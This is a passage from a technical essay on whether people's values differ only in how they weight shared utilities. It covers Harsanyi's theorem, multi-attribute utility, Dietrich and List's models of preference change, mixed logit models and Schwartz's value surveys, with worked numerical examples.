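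Harsanyi's proof relied on an extra assumption that he did not state. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) credit Domotor and Border with showing that the theorem does not need it, and *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a short proof using separating hyperplanes. Lin Zhou extended the theorem to infinitely many individuals in 1997. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) presents his version as assuming that there is a pair of lotteries that everyone strictly ranks the same way. The same condition came up when we counted non-negative shared utilities.

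The weights for a given u are unique if the shared utilities and the constant function are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then each shared utility has a pair of lotteries that differ on it and are equal on all the rest. Economists call this condition Independent Prospects, and we can use these pairs to measure the weights.

Aneri's three jobs meet the condition. A gamble with a one-third chance of the police job and a two-thirds chance of the third post has the same expected conformity score as conservation, 0.6, but its expected self-direction score is 0.067, compared with 0.7 for conservation. Her present utility is 0.36 for the gamble and 0.645 for conservation. Dividing the difference in utility, 0.285, by the difference in self-direction, 0.633, gives 0.45, her present weight on self-direction.

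Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use the same idea to infer how much weight a social planner gives to each person. They look for a pair of lotteries where one person prefers the first, another prefers the second, and the planner and everyone else are indifferent. The sizes of the two people's gains and losses then give the rate at which the planner trades one person's utility against the other's. They point out that Independent Prospects fails if two people have the same preferences, and that it requires more alternatives than people.

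### When the shared utilities agree and the agent does not

The Pareto condition can fail even if the shared utilities disagree about every pair of outcomes. Suppose a musician can devote her life to music, to her children, or divide it between them. Let v₁ measure how well a life goes musically and v₂ how well it goes for her as a parent.

| | Music | Children | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
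| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| u | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The shared utilities v₁ and v₂ rank the three lives in exactly opposite orders, so no comparison between two lives that are each certain could reveal a violation. But a coin flip between the life of music and the life with children has an expected value of 0.5 on both shared utilities, while the divided life has 0.6 on both. The musician still prefers the coin flip, because its expected utility for her is 0.95 and the divided life's utility is only 0.5.

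To find her weights, we solve three equations:

w₁ + b = 1

w₂ + b = 0.9

0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ + b = 0.5

The first two equations give w₁ = 1 − b and w₂ = 0.9 − b. Putting these into the third gives 1.14 − 0.2b = 0.5, so the only solution is b = 3.2, w₁ = −2.2 and w₂ = −2.3.

Read literally, these weights describe someone who wants her life to go badly both as a musician and as a parent. More likely, she values doing one thing wholeheartedly, which neither v₁ nor v₂ measures. Let h be 1 for the two undivided lives and 0 for the divided one. Then u = 0.2v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.48h + 0.32, with all weights positive. This describes her much better, but with three outcomes, we could have fit any preferences by adding a third shared utility. Her weights are also no longer unique, since 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 with a constant of 0.2 fit just as well. If we add a shared utility whenever someone violates the Pareto condition,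 nothing could count against the claim that people differ only in their weights.

In other cases, the violation is reasonable because we chose the wrong shared utilities. Suppose a stranded traveller can have a crate that scores 1 for food and 0 for water, a crate that scores 0 for food and 1 for water, or a mixed crate that scores 0.4 for each. A coin flip between the first two has an expected score of 0.5 for each, which is better than the mixed crate on both. She should still take the mixed crate if she needs some of each to survive. The Pareto condition is plausible for things whose value to a person does not depend on how much she gets of the others, but the value of food to the traveller depends on how much water she has.

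### Other shared utilities for the same preferences

Even when a representation exists, the agents' preferences do not determine which utilities they share. Suppose we replace Aneri's C and S, her scores for conformity and self-direction, with their sum C + S and difference C − S. Her present utility function, 0.55C + 0.45S, becomes 0.5(C + S) + 0.05(C − S), and we can rewrite her later function the same way.

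| Shared utilities | Weights now | Weights after police training |
|---|---|---|
| C and S | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| C + S and C − S | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Her two selves' own utility functions | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Each row describes the same preferences over jobs and lotteries. In the first row, training makes her care more about conformity and less about self-direction. In the second, her concern for the total stays constant and she comes to care more about the balance. In the last, one value completely replaces another. More generally, if W is the matrix of weights and V is the matrix of shared utilities, we can replace V with AV and W with WA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A, because WA⁻¹AV = WV. Requiring non-negative weights rules out some choices of A, but the weights in all three rows are non-negative.

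Even once we have settled on C and S, which of them matters more to Aneri depends on their units. Over the three jobs, conformity scores range from 0.5 to 0.8 and self-direction scores from 0.05 to 0.7. If we stretch both ranges to run from 0 to 1, her present weights become 0.165 for conformity and 0.2925 for self-direction, so the larger weight moves from conformity to self-direction. In any units, though, the ratio of her weight on conformity to her weight on self-direction would be about 3.3 times as large after training as it is now. Saying whether her weights as a whole have grown or shrunk would require a common scale for the two selves.

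### Weights inferred from one choice

Harsanyi's theorem is about agents who already have a utility function. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a related result, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong, to argue that people who do not have one should adopt one. Someone may care about her own welfare, her family's and the survival of civilisation, but have no consistent way of trading them off. Let V₁, …, Vₖ be the expected amounts of these goods under a policy, and suppose she can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random. A policy is a Pareto optimum if no other policy is at least as good on every Vᵢ and better on some. The result is that every Pareto optimum maximises c₁V₁ + … + cₖVₖ for some non-negative constants c₁, …, cₖ that are not all zero.

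*Proof of fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) gives the detailed proof, which again uses a hyperplane. The combinations of values she can achieve form a convex set. This set does not overlap with the set of combinations that would be better in every respect than her chosen policy, so a hyperplane separates the two, and its slope gives the constants. The post concludes that she has reason to start maximising certain weighted sums, because she would get more of some things she values and less of none.

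Some readers objected that the weights can change with the options. For example, a person might care about two things and always choose so that she expects equal amounts of both. On one occasion she can have any mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the numbers are the amounts of the two things. She chooses (0.5, 0.5), which maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are equal. On another occasion she can have any mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 3). She chooses (0.75, 0.75), which maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Both choices are Pareto optima, but no single set of weights fits both. If we infer her weights from each choice separately, we will wrongly conclude that her values changed.

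In the discussion of the post, defenders replied that she should choose a policy for all her future decisions at once. This is a good reply because her rule is wasteful. If the two occasions are equally likely, her rule gives her an average of 0.625 of each thing. If she instead took (1, 0) on the first occasion and (0.25, 2.25) on the second, she would average 0.625 of the first thing and 1.125 of the second. That policy maximises a weighted sum on both occasions, with weights of 3 to 1.

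However, the weights then depend on her beliefs about which options she will face. Suppose she now aims for equal amounts on average over her whole policy, and wants as much as possible of each. If the two occasions are equally likely, her best policy requires weights of 3 to 1. If the first occasion is 90% likely, it requires equal weights. An addendum to the post accepts a similar point from the commenter Wei Dai and others, and adds that it is unclear whether she should use her present beliefs or her earlier ones. The theorem gives her a reason to be consistent, but the weights may reflect her circumstances as much as her values.

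Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey study a model in which agents choose at random, with probabilities that come from a distribution over utility functions. They prove that if, for every set of options, a planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, with weights that may differ from set to set, then the same weights work for every set. But the planner's probabilities must also come from a distribution over utility functions, so her choices are already consistent in a way that the choices in the example above are not. The weights here also apply to choice probabilities rather than to utilities. Someone who follows C with probability 0.55 and S with probability 0.45 will choose the police job over conservation 55% of the time, whereas someone who maximises 0.55C + 0.45S will never choose it.

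### Different attitudes to risk

People can agree on the shared utilities and their weights and still have no weights representation. Suppose Aneri has a cautious friend. Both rank jobs by s = 0.55C + 0.45S, so they agree on every choice between two jobs when no risk is involved. But Aneri's utility for a job is s, while her friend's is √s.

Suppose three jobs score 0, 0.25 and 1 on conformity, and each has the same score on self-direction. A gamble with a 25% chance of the best job and a 75% chance of the worst has an expected score of 0.25 on both features, the same as the middle job. Aneri is indifferent between the gamble and the middle job. Her friend prefers the middle job, because the friend's utility is 0.5 for that job and 0.25 in expectation for the gamble. Any weighted sum of C and S would give the two options equal utility, so no weights, even negative ones, fit the friend's preferences.

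We could add √s to the list of shared utilities, but this soon becomes unwieldy. Suppose that each of n people has the utility function s raised to a different positive power. These n functions and the constant function are linearly independent, as long as there are at least n + 1 different positive levels of s. The rank is therefore n, so we need as many shared utilities as there are people, even though the people differ only in one number, the power.

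This problem is related to an old dispute about Harsanyi's theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. Börgers and Choo mention the complaint that the theorem's utility functions only represent preferences, while utilitarianism needs them to measure something more basic. For a constructivist about utility, Aneri and her friend have different utilities. A realist can say that Aneri values each job as strongly as her friend does, and that the two differ only in how they respond to risk. The realist could then hold that people's values differ only in weights, even though their utility functions differ in other ways. But she would need a way to measure strength of value that does not rely on gambles.

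### Preferences that leave some questions open

So far every agent has been able to compare any two lotteries, but someone facing a transformative choice often can't. She may be sure that the conservation job is better than the third post but have no settled preference between conservation and the police. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that a person might be unable to decide between some alternatives. They said this would lead to a utility with many dimensions, but did not develop the idea.

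*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) drops completeness but keeps independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. It shows that there is then a set of utility functions such that the agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's on every function in the set. This is a multi-utility representation. If Aneri's settled preferences are those on which C and S agree, then C and S form such a set, and each of her possible selves fills in the missing comparisons by choosing weights.

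Dubra and colleagues also prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same incomplete preferences exactly when they generate the same weighted sums, allowing non-negative weights, any added constants, and limits of such sums. This removes most of the freedom to choose different shared utilities. Ignoring constants, the non-negative weighted sums of C and S form a cone with C and S as its edges. C + S and C − S generate a different cone, so they represent different preferences. If someone's settled preferences come from finitely many linearly independent shared utilities, knowing all of those preferences fixes the utilities except for their zeros and units.

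We can't learn as much from a single self's complete preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that incomplete preferences of this kind always have an "Aumann utility", a single utility function that respects all the settled preferences and indifferences. They construct one as a weighted sum of functions from the set. They also note that we can't recover the incomplete preferences from it. If an officer maximises 0.8C + 0.2S, we can no longer tell from her choices which of her preferences she once regarded as open.

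Continuity also matters. A parent might refuse any increase in danger to her child, however small, for any amount of money, but take more money when the danger is the same. She satisfies strong Pareto for safety and money, but no finite weight on safety is large enough to describe her, so she has no utility function in the ordinary sense. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers such people, in which utilities can be lists of numbers and weights are linear operations on those lists. One of their examples is a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable and regards either as infinitely more valuable than money. The Pareto condition still implies that a person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the shared utilities, but we can no longer describe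 how two such people differ with one ordinary number for each shared utility.

### What would make the claim informative?

The claim that people differ only in their weights has little content unless there are far fewer shared utilities than people or outcomes. But the claim is supposed to cover Aneri's two selves, and two shared utilities can fit any two selves, so we also need a way to identify the shared utilities without starting from the preferences we want to explain. For example, we might ask people who know the jobs to score them for conformity and self-direction without saying which job they would like. Features like these can serve as shared utilities only if their contributions to a person's utility add up.

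The weights must also stay the same when new options or considerations come up. Harsanyi's theorem does not guarantee this, because it applies to one fixed list of utility functions. Börgers and Choo observe that the theorem allows a planner to give someone almost no weight because his preferences show bad taste, or extra weight because they differ from everyone else's. They rule out extra weight for being different with a separability axiom, which makes the rate of exchange between two people depend only on those two people's preferences. They need a further axiom to rule out a low weight for bad taste. Aneri would need an assumption like separability if we added salary to her list. If her rate of exchange between conformity and self-direction changed whenever we mentioned another feature, the weights she found for one list of features would not help her with a different list.

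When these requirements are met, we can make predictions about jobs that we didn't use to find the weights. Suppose Aneri hears of a fourth job, which scores 0.7 on conformity and 0.4 on self-direction. We can't predict her utility for it from indicator functions for the first three jobs. But its scores are halfway between those of the police and conservation jobs, so anyone whose utility function is a weighted sum of C and S must be indifferent between the fourth job and a coin flip between those two. This holds for Aneri now and for the officer she might become, whatever their weights. If either is not indifferent, she cares about something besides C and S, or she does not combine them by adding.

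## When do features of outcomes supply the shared utilities?

Multi-attribute utility theory lets us check from Aneri's preferences whether she adds the utilities of conformity and self-direction, as a weights representation requires. The theory describes an outcome as a list of levels, one for each feature, and gives the conditions under which the utility of the whole list is the sum of separate utilities for the levels. Peter Fishburn proved several of its main results in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a practical tool in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

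### Additive independence

Suppose a job can be high or low on conformity and high or low on self-direction, and Aneri has a choice between two coin flips. The first gives her a job that is high on both features if the coin lands heads and low on both if it lands tails. The second gives her a job with high conformity and low self-direction on heads, and the reverse on tails. Both flips give her a 50% chance of high conformity and a 50% chance of high self-direction. They differ only in which levels occur together. Her preferences satisfy additive independence if such differences never matter to her, meaning that she is indifferent between any two lotteries when each level of each feature is as likely in one as in the other.

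If her utility is a sum of single-feature utilities, additive independence follows, because her expected utility is the sum of their expected values, and each of these depends only on the probabilities for one feature.

For the converse, suppose there are k features and every combination of levels is possible. Choose a reference outcome r, set U(r) = 0, and let x be any other outcome. Consider a lottery that gives x with probability 1/k and r otherwise. Compare it with a lottery that gives equal chances of k outcomes, each of which takes one feature's level from x and all the others from r. In both lotteries, feature j is at x's level with probability 1/k and at r's level otherwise, so the agent is indifferent between them. Multiplying both expected utilities by k gives

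U(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₖ(xₖ),

where uⱼ(xⱼ) is the utility of having level xⱼ on feature j and the reference level on everything else.

If r is the outcome with the worst level of every feature, we can write each uⱼ as wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The weight wⱼ is then the utility the agent gains when feature j goes from worst to best and nothing else changes.

### Agreement on one feature at a time

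Under additive independence, each person's utility function is a sum of functions, one for each feature, but these functions may differ between two people. If both people satisfy additive independence, their utility functions differ only in their weights exactly when, for each feature, they agree on how to rank lotteries that vary that feature and hold the others fixed.

To see why, let feature j vary alone. The other features add the same constant to every option, so uⱼ represents one person's preferences over these lotteries and uⱼ′ represents the other's. If the two people agree, uⱼ′ must be aⱼuⱼ + bⱼ for some positive aⱼ, because preferences over lotteries fix a utility function up to a multiplier and a constant. Adding up the features gives

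U′ = a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ + b.

Conversely, if U′ has this form and every aⱼ is positive, the two people agree about each feature taken alone. Someone who doesn't care about a feature gives it zero weight, so we have to exempt her from the test for that feature. Someone who ranks lotteries over the feature in the opposite order gives it a negative weight.

People can pass this test and still disagree about almost every job, but passing it takes more than agreeing on which levels are better. Suppose Aneri values every extra pound of salary equally, while a friend values salary by its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed. Both want higher salaries. They can choose between £36,000 for certain and a coin flip between £20,000 and £60,000, in jobs that are otherwise the same. Aneri takes the coin flip, which pays £40,000 on average. Her friend takes the £36,000, because to him the coin flip is worth only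 as much as a certain £34,641, the square root of 20,000 × 60,000. No single utility function for salary fits both of them, whatever weights we choose.

### A weight belongs to a range

Rescaling Aneri's two scores changed which of them had the larger weight, so a remark such as "salary matters less to me than independence" means little until we know which salaries and how much independence the speaker has in mind. Suppose Aneri's utility for a job is 0.02 for every £1,000 of salary plus 0.6 times its self-direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. Her weights depend on which salaries are on offer:

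| Salaries on offer | Gain from lowest to highest salary | Gain from least to most self-direction | Weights, scaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 to £35,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| £25,000 to £85,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

Her preferences are the same in both rows. But if she uses the first row's weights for the second list of jobs, she will choose badly. For example, if one job pays £85,000 and scores 0.2 on self-direction and another pays £25,000 and scores 1, her utilities for them are 1.82 and 1.1, so she should take the first. With the old weights and the new salary scale, the first job gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the second gets 0.75, so she would take the second.

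The same mistake can make it look as if Aneri's values have changed. If she says salary now matters more to her, she may have new values, or she may have started looking at jobs with a wider range of pay. Before comparing the weights of two people or two selves, we have to fix the same best and worst levels for both.

### Features that are worth more together

Someone thinking of emigrating may care about living in Lisbon and about speaking good Portuguese, and care most about having both. Let v₁ be 1 if she lives in Lisbon and 0 if she does not, and let v₂ measure her Portuguese from 0 to 1. Suppose her utility function is

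U = 0.2v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.7v₁v₂.

Lisbon without fluent Portuguese is worth 0.2 to her, fluent Portuguese without Lisbon is worth 0.1, both together are worth 1, and neither is worth 0. A coin flip between both and neither has an expected utility of 0.5, while a coin flip between Lisbon alone and fluent Portuguese alone has an expected utility of 0.15. She therefore prefers the first flip even though each feature is equally likely in both, which violates additive independence.

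The formula has this shape whenever a person's ranking of lotteries over each feature stays the same at every level of the other, a condition called mutual utility independence. Suppose v₁ and v₂ each run from 0 to 1, and U runs from 0 when both are at their worst to 1 when both are at their best. For any fixed level of the second feature, U must be a multiple of v₁ plus a constant, and both the multiple and the constant may depend on v₂. When v₁ is 0, U must itself be a multiple of v₂, which we can write as w₂v₂. When v₁ is 1, it must rise from some value w₁ to 1 as v₂ goes from 0 to 1, so it is w₁ + (1 − w₁)v₂. The multiple of v₁ is the difference between these two expressions, and therefore

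U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)v₁v₂.

Now suppose a second emigrant has the utility function 0.4v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.3v₁v₂. She and the first emigrant rank all single-feature lotteries alike, and both prefer the coin flip between both features and neither. But any weighted sum of v₁ and v₂ would make the two coin flips equally good, so the women's utility functions are not different weightings of v₁ and v₂. Agreement on single-feature lotteries is enough to show that people share these utilities only if they satisfy additive independence.

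We can restore the weights representation by adding the product v₁v₂ to the shared utilities. One woman then has weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the other has weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But the list grows quickly with more features, and including a term for every combination of ten features gives 1,023 shared utilities. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, so 1,023 shared utilities and a constant can fit any preferences. Allowing products of two features but not of three or more is a better compromise. It gives 55 shared utilities for ten features, and there are still many preferences that the representation can't fit.

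The weight on a product can also be negative when a person likes both features. Someone who wants a car and a good train service, but has much less use for either once she has the other, might have the utility function 0.8v₁ + 0.7v₂ − 0.5v₁v₂. We can avoid the negative weight by replacing the product with v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, which is 1 if she has at least one way to travel. Her weights are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. These weights describe her better, but the emigrants would need negative weights on a shared utility of that kind.

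### When the features that matter change

Aneri's features always matter to her, and only their weights change. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) instead models a change of preference as a change in which features motivate a person at all. Dietrich and List call the set of features that motivate a person at a given time that person's motivational state. After an attack of gallstones, for example, someone may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich, even if she has learned nothing new about the food.

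In this model, an outcome either has a feature or lacks it, and the person's preferences satisfy two axioms:

- She is indifferent between two outcomes if they have the same features among those that currently move her.
- If more features come to move her, but neither of two outcomes has any of the new ones, her preference between those two outcomes does not change.

Suppose also that whenever two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the features they share. Dietrich and List prove that the axioms then hold exactly when one fixed ranking of combinations of features underlies her preferences in every state. They call this ranking her weighing relation. To find which of two outcomes she prefers, we ignore the features that do not move her at the time and see which remaining combination ranks higher.

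In one of their examples, a cake can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person has a fixed ranking of these combinations, with "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then "neither". She prefers a cake that is only healthy to one that is only sweet when both features motivate her, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness does.

We need further assumptions to test the model. For example, if at most three features can motivate a person at once, she can sort outcomes into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference. Someone who distinguishes nine would refute that assumption. Dietrich and List also propose linking motivational states to circumstances we can observe, such as a person's social role or how the options are described to her.

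### When the fixed ranking is a sum

We can represent the cake-eater's ranking by adding weights, 2 for healthy and 1 for sweet, and setting a weight to 0 while its feature does not move her. Her preferences then change only because fixed weights are switched on and off. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, treat this additive form as an important special case because it fits the way philosophers talk about weighing reasons for and against an option. Without additivity, a feature that counts in favour of an option in one setting may count against it in another.

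Dietrich and List's axioms do not guarantee weights, or even a transitive ranking of combinations of features. Suppose every car on the market has exactly two of three features: fast, big and environmentally friendly ("green"). When only speed and size move a buyer, she prefers the fast, green car to the big, green one, so she ranks "fast" above "big". When only size and greenness move her, she ranks "big" above "green", and when only speed and greenness do, she ranks "green" above "fast". Her preferences among the cars are transitive in every state and satisfy both axioms, but no weights fit this circular ranking. Dietrich and List show that the circle cannot arise if a mild condition on the possible states holds and, for every combination of features that could occur together, some outcome has exactly those features.

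A stronger version of the second axiom brings us closer to weights. It requires that her preference between two outcomes stay the same when new features start to motivate her, as long as the outcomes do not differ in those features. If any subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, we can then choose a separable ranking, which means that adding the same features to two combinations never changes their order. But Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that even a separable ranking may not come from weights. With features a, b, c, d and e, such a ranking can place {a, c} above {d}, {a, d} above {b, c}, {c, d} above {a, e}, and {b, e} above {a, c, d}. If weights represented this ranking, adding up the four inequalities would give 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e on both sides, so this sum would have to be greater than itself.

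Additivity is easier to obtain when features come in degrees. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe outcomes by their positions on several continuous dimensions and assume that preferences are continuous. They use similar axioms and require at least three dimensions that would each affect the person's preferences if it alone moved her. The axioms then hold exactly when there are fixed functions v₁, …, vₖ such that, in any state S, she ranks outcomes by

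u_S(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over the dimensions j in S.

They prove this by showing that her preferences in state S are the ones she would have if every dimension motivated her but the outcomes differed only on the dimensions in S. Her preferences when every dimension motivates her are therefore separable, and the sum follows from a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1960.

This is a weights representation in which every weight is 0 or 1. Dietrich and List's 2012 paper has a simple example based on a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player motivated only by her own payoff will defect whatever the other does. If the other player's payoff starts to motivate her too, and she ranks outcomes by the total, she will always cooperate.

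But people can care about others to a degree. If her weight on the other player's payoff is w, cooperating with a cooperator gives her 2 + 2w and defecting gives her 3. Against a defector, cooperating gives her 3w and defecting gives her 1 + w. Either way, she should cooperate if w is more than 0.5. Someone whose weight grows from 0.4 to 0.6 will switch from defecting to cooperating, although she cared about the same two payoffs throughout. Dietrich and List mention degrees of salience as a possible extension of their model.

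Aneri's change is also one of degree, so the model can't describe it with conformity and self-direction alone, but it could with a third feature. Suppose police training leaves her utility function at 0.55C + 0.45S but makes her care about camaraderie too, and camaraderie happens to go with conformity in all the jobs she knows, contributing 1.25C. Her new utility function is 1.8C + 0.45S, which represents the same preferences as 0.8C + 0.2S. From her preferences over these jobs, we can't tell whether she has given an old feature more weight or started to care about a new one, but we could find out by offering her a job with strict rules and no colleagues.

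### Sums for certain outcomes and sums for lotteries

The results about weighing relations concern outcomes that are certain, and additivity for those outcomes does not guarantee additivity for lotteries. The first emigrant ranks her four simplest outcomes, from best to worst, as both, Lisbon alone, Portuguese alone, and neither. Weights of 2 for Lisbon and 1 for Portuguese fit this ranking, but they wrongly imply that she is indifferent between the two coin flips.

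The difference is easy to miss because economists often use utility functions that are products, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Suppose two people both rank riskless outcomes by x₁x₂. They must choose between two coin flips, one that yields (4, 4) or (1, 1) and one that yields (4, 1) or (1, 4). The first person maximises the expected product, so she prefers the first flip, which has an expected product of 8.5 rather than 4. The second maximises the expected logarithm of the product, so she is indifferent. Only the second person's preferences satisfy additive independence, even though both would make the same choices between riskless outcomes.

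Dietrich and List extend their theorem to lotteries by assuming that the person maximises expected utility in each state. If the axioms apply only to outcomes that are certain, her utility function in each state is an increasing transformation of the sum, and the transformation can differ between states. She might be cautious when salary moves her, for example, and take large risks when fame does. Her utility function must be the sum itself, up to the usual multiplier and constant, only if the axioms also apply to lotteries. So when different features come to move her, more than the weights may change.

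### Why a feature starts to matter

Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain why a feature starts or stops motivating a person, but their 2013 paper sketches some possibilities. A feature might start to motivate her once she can distinguish the outcomes that have it from those that don't, once she understands what it involves, or once she pays attention to it. For example, a policymaker may know that a policy will lead to war but remain unmoved because she has only an abstract idea of war. A war survivor's vivid report might change that.

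Without some such explanation, the model is more useful for describing a change of values than for predicting one. A woman considering having a child can list many features of family life, but the axioms don't determine which of them will motivate her a year after the birth. The ranking that the model treats as fixed might also change, and Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can alter it. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that the model does not cover cases in which a person forms a preference where she had none. Dietrich and List say their approach leaves room for incomplete preferences, but that does not explain how a person forms the missing ones.

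Dietrich and List also offer a second reading of the model, on which the fixed ranking is a constant preference over outcomes as the person perceives them, and only her perception changes. This is close to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes stay the same, except that for them the change is in the time and money her options require, rather than in how she sees those options. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between the two readings.

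### Random weights can fit almost any choices

Economists who study choices among cars, journeys or groceries often assume that everyone values the same features with different weights. In a mixed logit model, each alternative i has a list of features xᵢ, and a person with the list of weights a gets utility xᵢ·a from it, plus a random term. For random terms with a particular distribution, she chooses i from the available alternatives with probability

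exp(xᵢ·a) / (exp(x₁·a) + … + exp(x_J·a)),

where J is the number of alternatives. The model averages this probability over the distribution of weights in the population.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that models of this kind can approximate almost any pattern of choices by utility-maximising people as closely as we like. They assume that utility is a bounded, continuous function of the alternatives' attributes and the person's characteristics, that these attributes and characteristics vary within bounded limits, that there is a maximum number of alternatives, and that ties have probability zero. Then, for any margin of error, some finite list of features and some distribution of weights reproduce every choice probability to within that margin. They approximate the true utility function by a polynomial, whose terms become the features and whose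 coefficients, which vary from person to person, become the weights.

People need not think about these features when they choose. Suppose a restaurant serves three curries, with heat levels 1, 2 and 3. If people differ only in their weight on heat, then apart from random noise everyone's favourite is the hottest or the mildest. We can allow for people who prefer the medium curry by adding the square of heat as a second feature. Someone with a weight of 4 on heat and −1 on its square ranks the medium curry first. These two features can produce any ranking of the three curries, so we can describe any mixture of tastes as different weights on heat and heat squared. This description would fit just as well if the customers chose by colour, habit or the name on the menu.

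*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) determines how many features this much freedom requires when the alternatives are fixed. Models with random weights can approximate every mixture of rankings, across all sets of alternatives, exactly when the alternatives' lists of features are affinely independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others with weights, positive or negative, that sum to 1. With J alternatives, this requires at least J − 1 features, and J − 1 are nearly always enough. J − 1 is also the largest number of shared utilities that any group needs for J outcomes when weights can be negative.

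A good fit is therefore evidence of shared values only if the model could have fitted badly. McFadden and Train say that we can interpret the random weights as differences in taste or treat the whole model as a flexible approximation, and their theorem gives no reason to prefer the first interpretation. They also note that the theorem doesn't show how many features a good approximation will need. They cite simulations in which fairly simple models captured quite complex differences between people. A good fit is stronger evidence of shared values if the features are few and we chose them in advance.

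Models with few features can fail. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* gives an example with four DVDs and two features, in which no model that uses weights on those features can approximate half of the 24 possible rankings well. No such model can predict much switching between the first and third DVDs. Suppose a shop has to drop either the first or the second DVD, and customers who can't get the first would buy the third, which earns the shop the most. A quarter of customers want the second DVD and would otherwise buy nothing. A shop that relies on the two-feature model may drop the second DVD and lose those customers.

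## Do people's values in fact differ mainly in weights?

To test whether people share values and differ only in weights, we need a short list of values drawn up before anyone looks at the preferences it has to explain. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed such a list in 1992, with ten basic values that people everywhere recognise but rank differently. They are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone). He arranged them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and values that conflict on opposite sides. Conformity is next to tradition and security and opposite self-direction and stimulation, so on his theory Aneri's two features should conflict.

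*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) describes how psychologists measure these values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate three to eight items for each value as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the Portrait Value Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each one is to them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Someone's adjusted score for conformity therefore measures how important it is to them relative to their other values, but doesn't show whether they care more about everything than someone else does.

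Schwartz's 1992 paper reported tests in 20 countries, and the European Social Survey now includes a 21-item version of his values questionnaire. Bardi and colleagues think samples from around the world have firmly established that the values form a circular structure and mean the same thing across cultures. Even the rankings have much in common, since benevolence usually comes first.

The circle also describes how values change. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies which found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. If we subtract each person's average, a rise in one score guarantees a fall in at least one other, so only the choice of which values fall is informative. Aneri's imagined change, with conformity up and self-direction down, follows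 this pattern.

### What a shared questionnaire leaves open

The circle might have failed to appear in some countries, so finding it is real evidence that people organise their values in similar ways. But it is weak evidence that they share utilities, because everyone who fills in the questionnaire gets ten scores, whatever their preferences, and so any two people will seem to differ only in their scores.

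One problem is whether the same rating means the same thing in different groups. A simple model of how a person answers an item is

rating = a + b × (importance of the value to her) + error.

Tests of measurement invariance check whether the same items go together in each group, then whether b is the same, and then whether a is. If a differs, two groups can care equally about conformity and still have different average ratings. Sometimes the items don't go together. Among the police recruits in Bardi and colleagues' study, ratings of wealth and social power, which both belong to the value "power", were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12). The researchers dropped wealth from the measure.

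Passing all these tests would show that equal ratings reflect equal importance. For utilities to be shared, people must also rank lotteries over each feature alone in the same way. Two recruits might both give conformity a 6, but if one is thinking of obeying the law and the other of deferring to her parents, they would score the same job differently. Similarly, Bardi and colleagues made no prediction about security for the police, because officers protect public order but put themselves in danger.

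Ratings also leave out trade-offs. Suppose two applicants both rate conformity 6 and self-direction 5. One would give up 0.1 on a job's self-direction score to gain 0.1 on conformity, while the other would give up only 0.03. Both can have answered honestly, because the questionnaire didn't specify how much of one value they would have to lose to gain some of the other. To find their weights, we would have to see them choose between jobs that differ on both features.

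### Selection and socialisation

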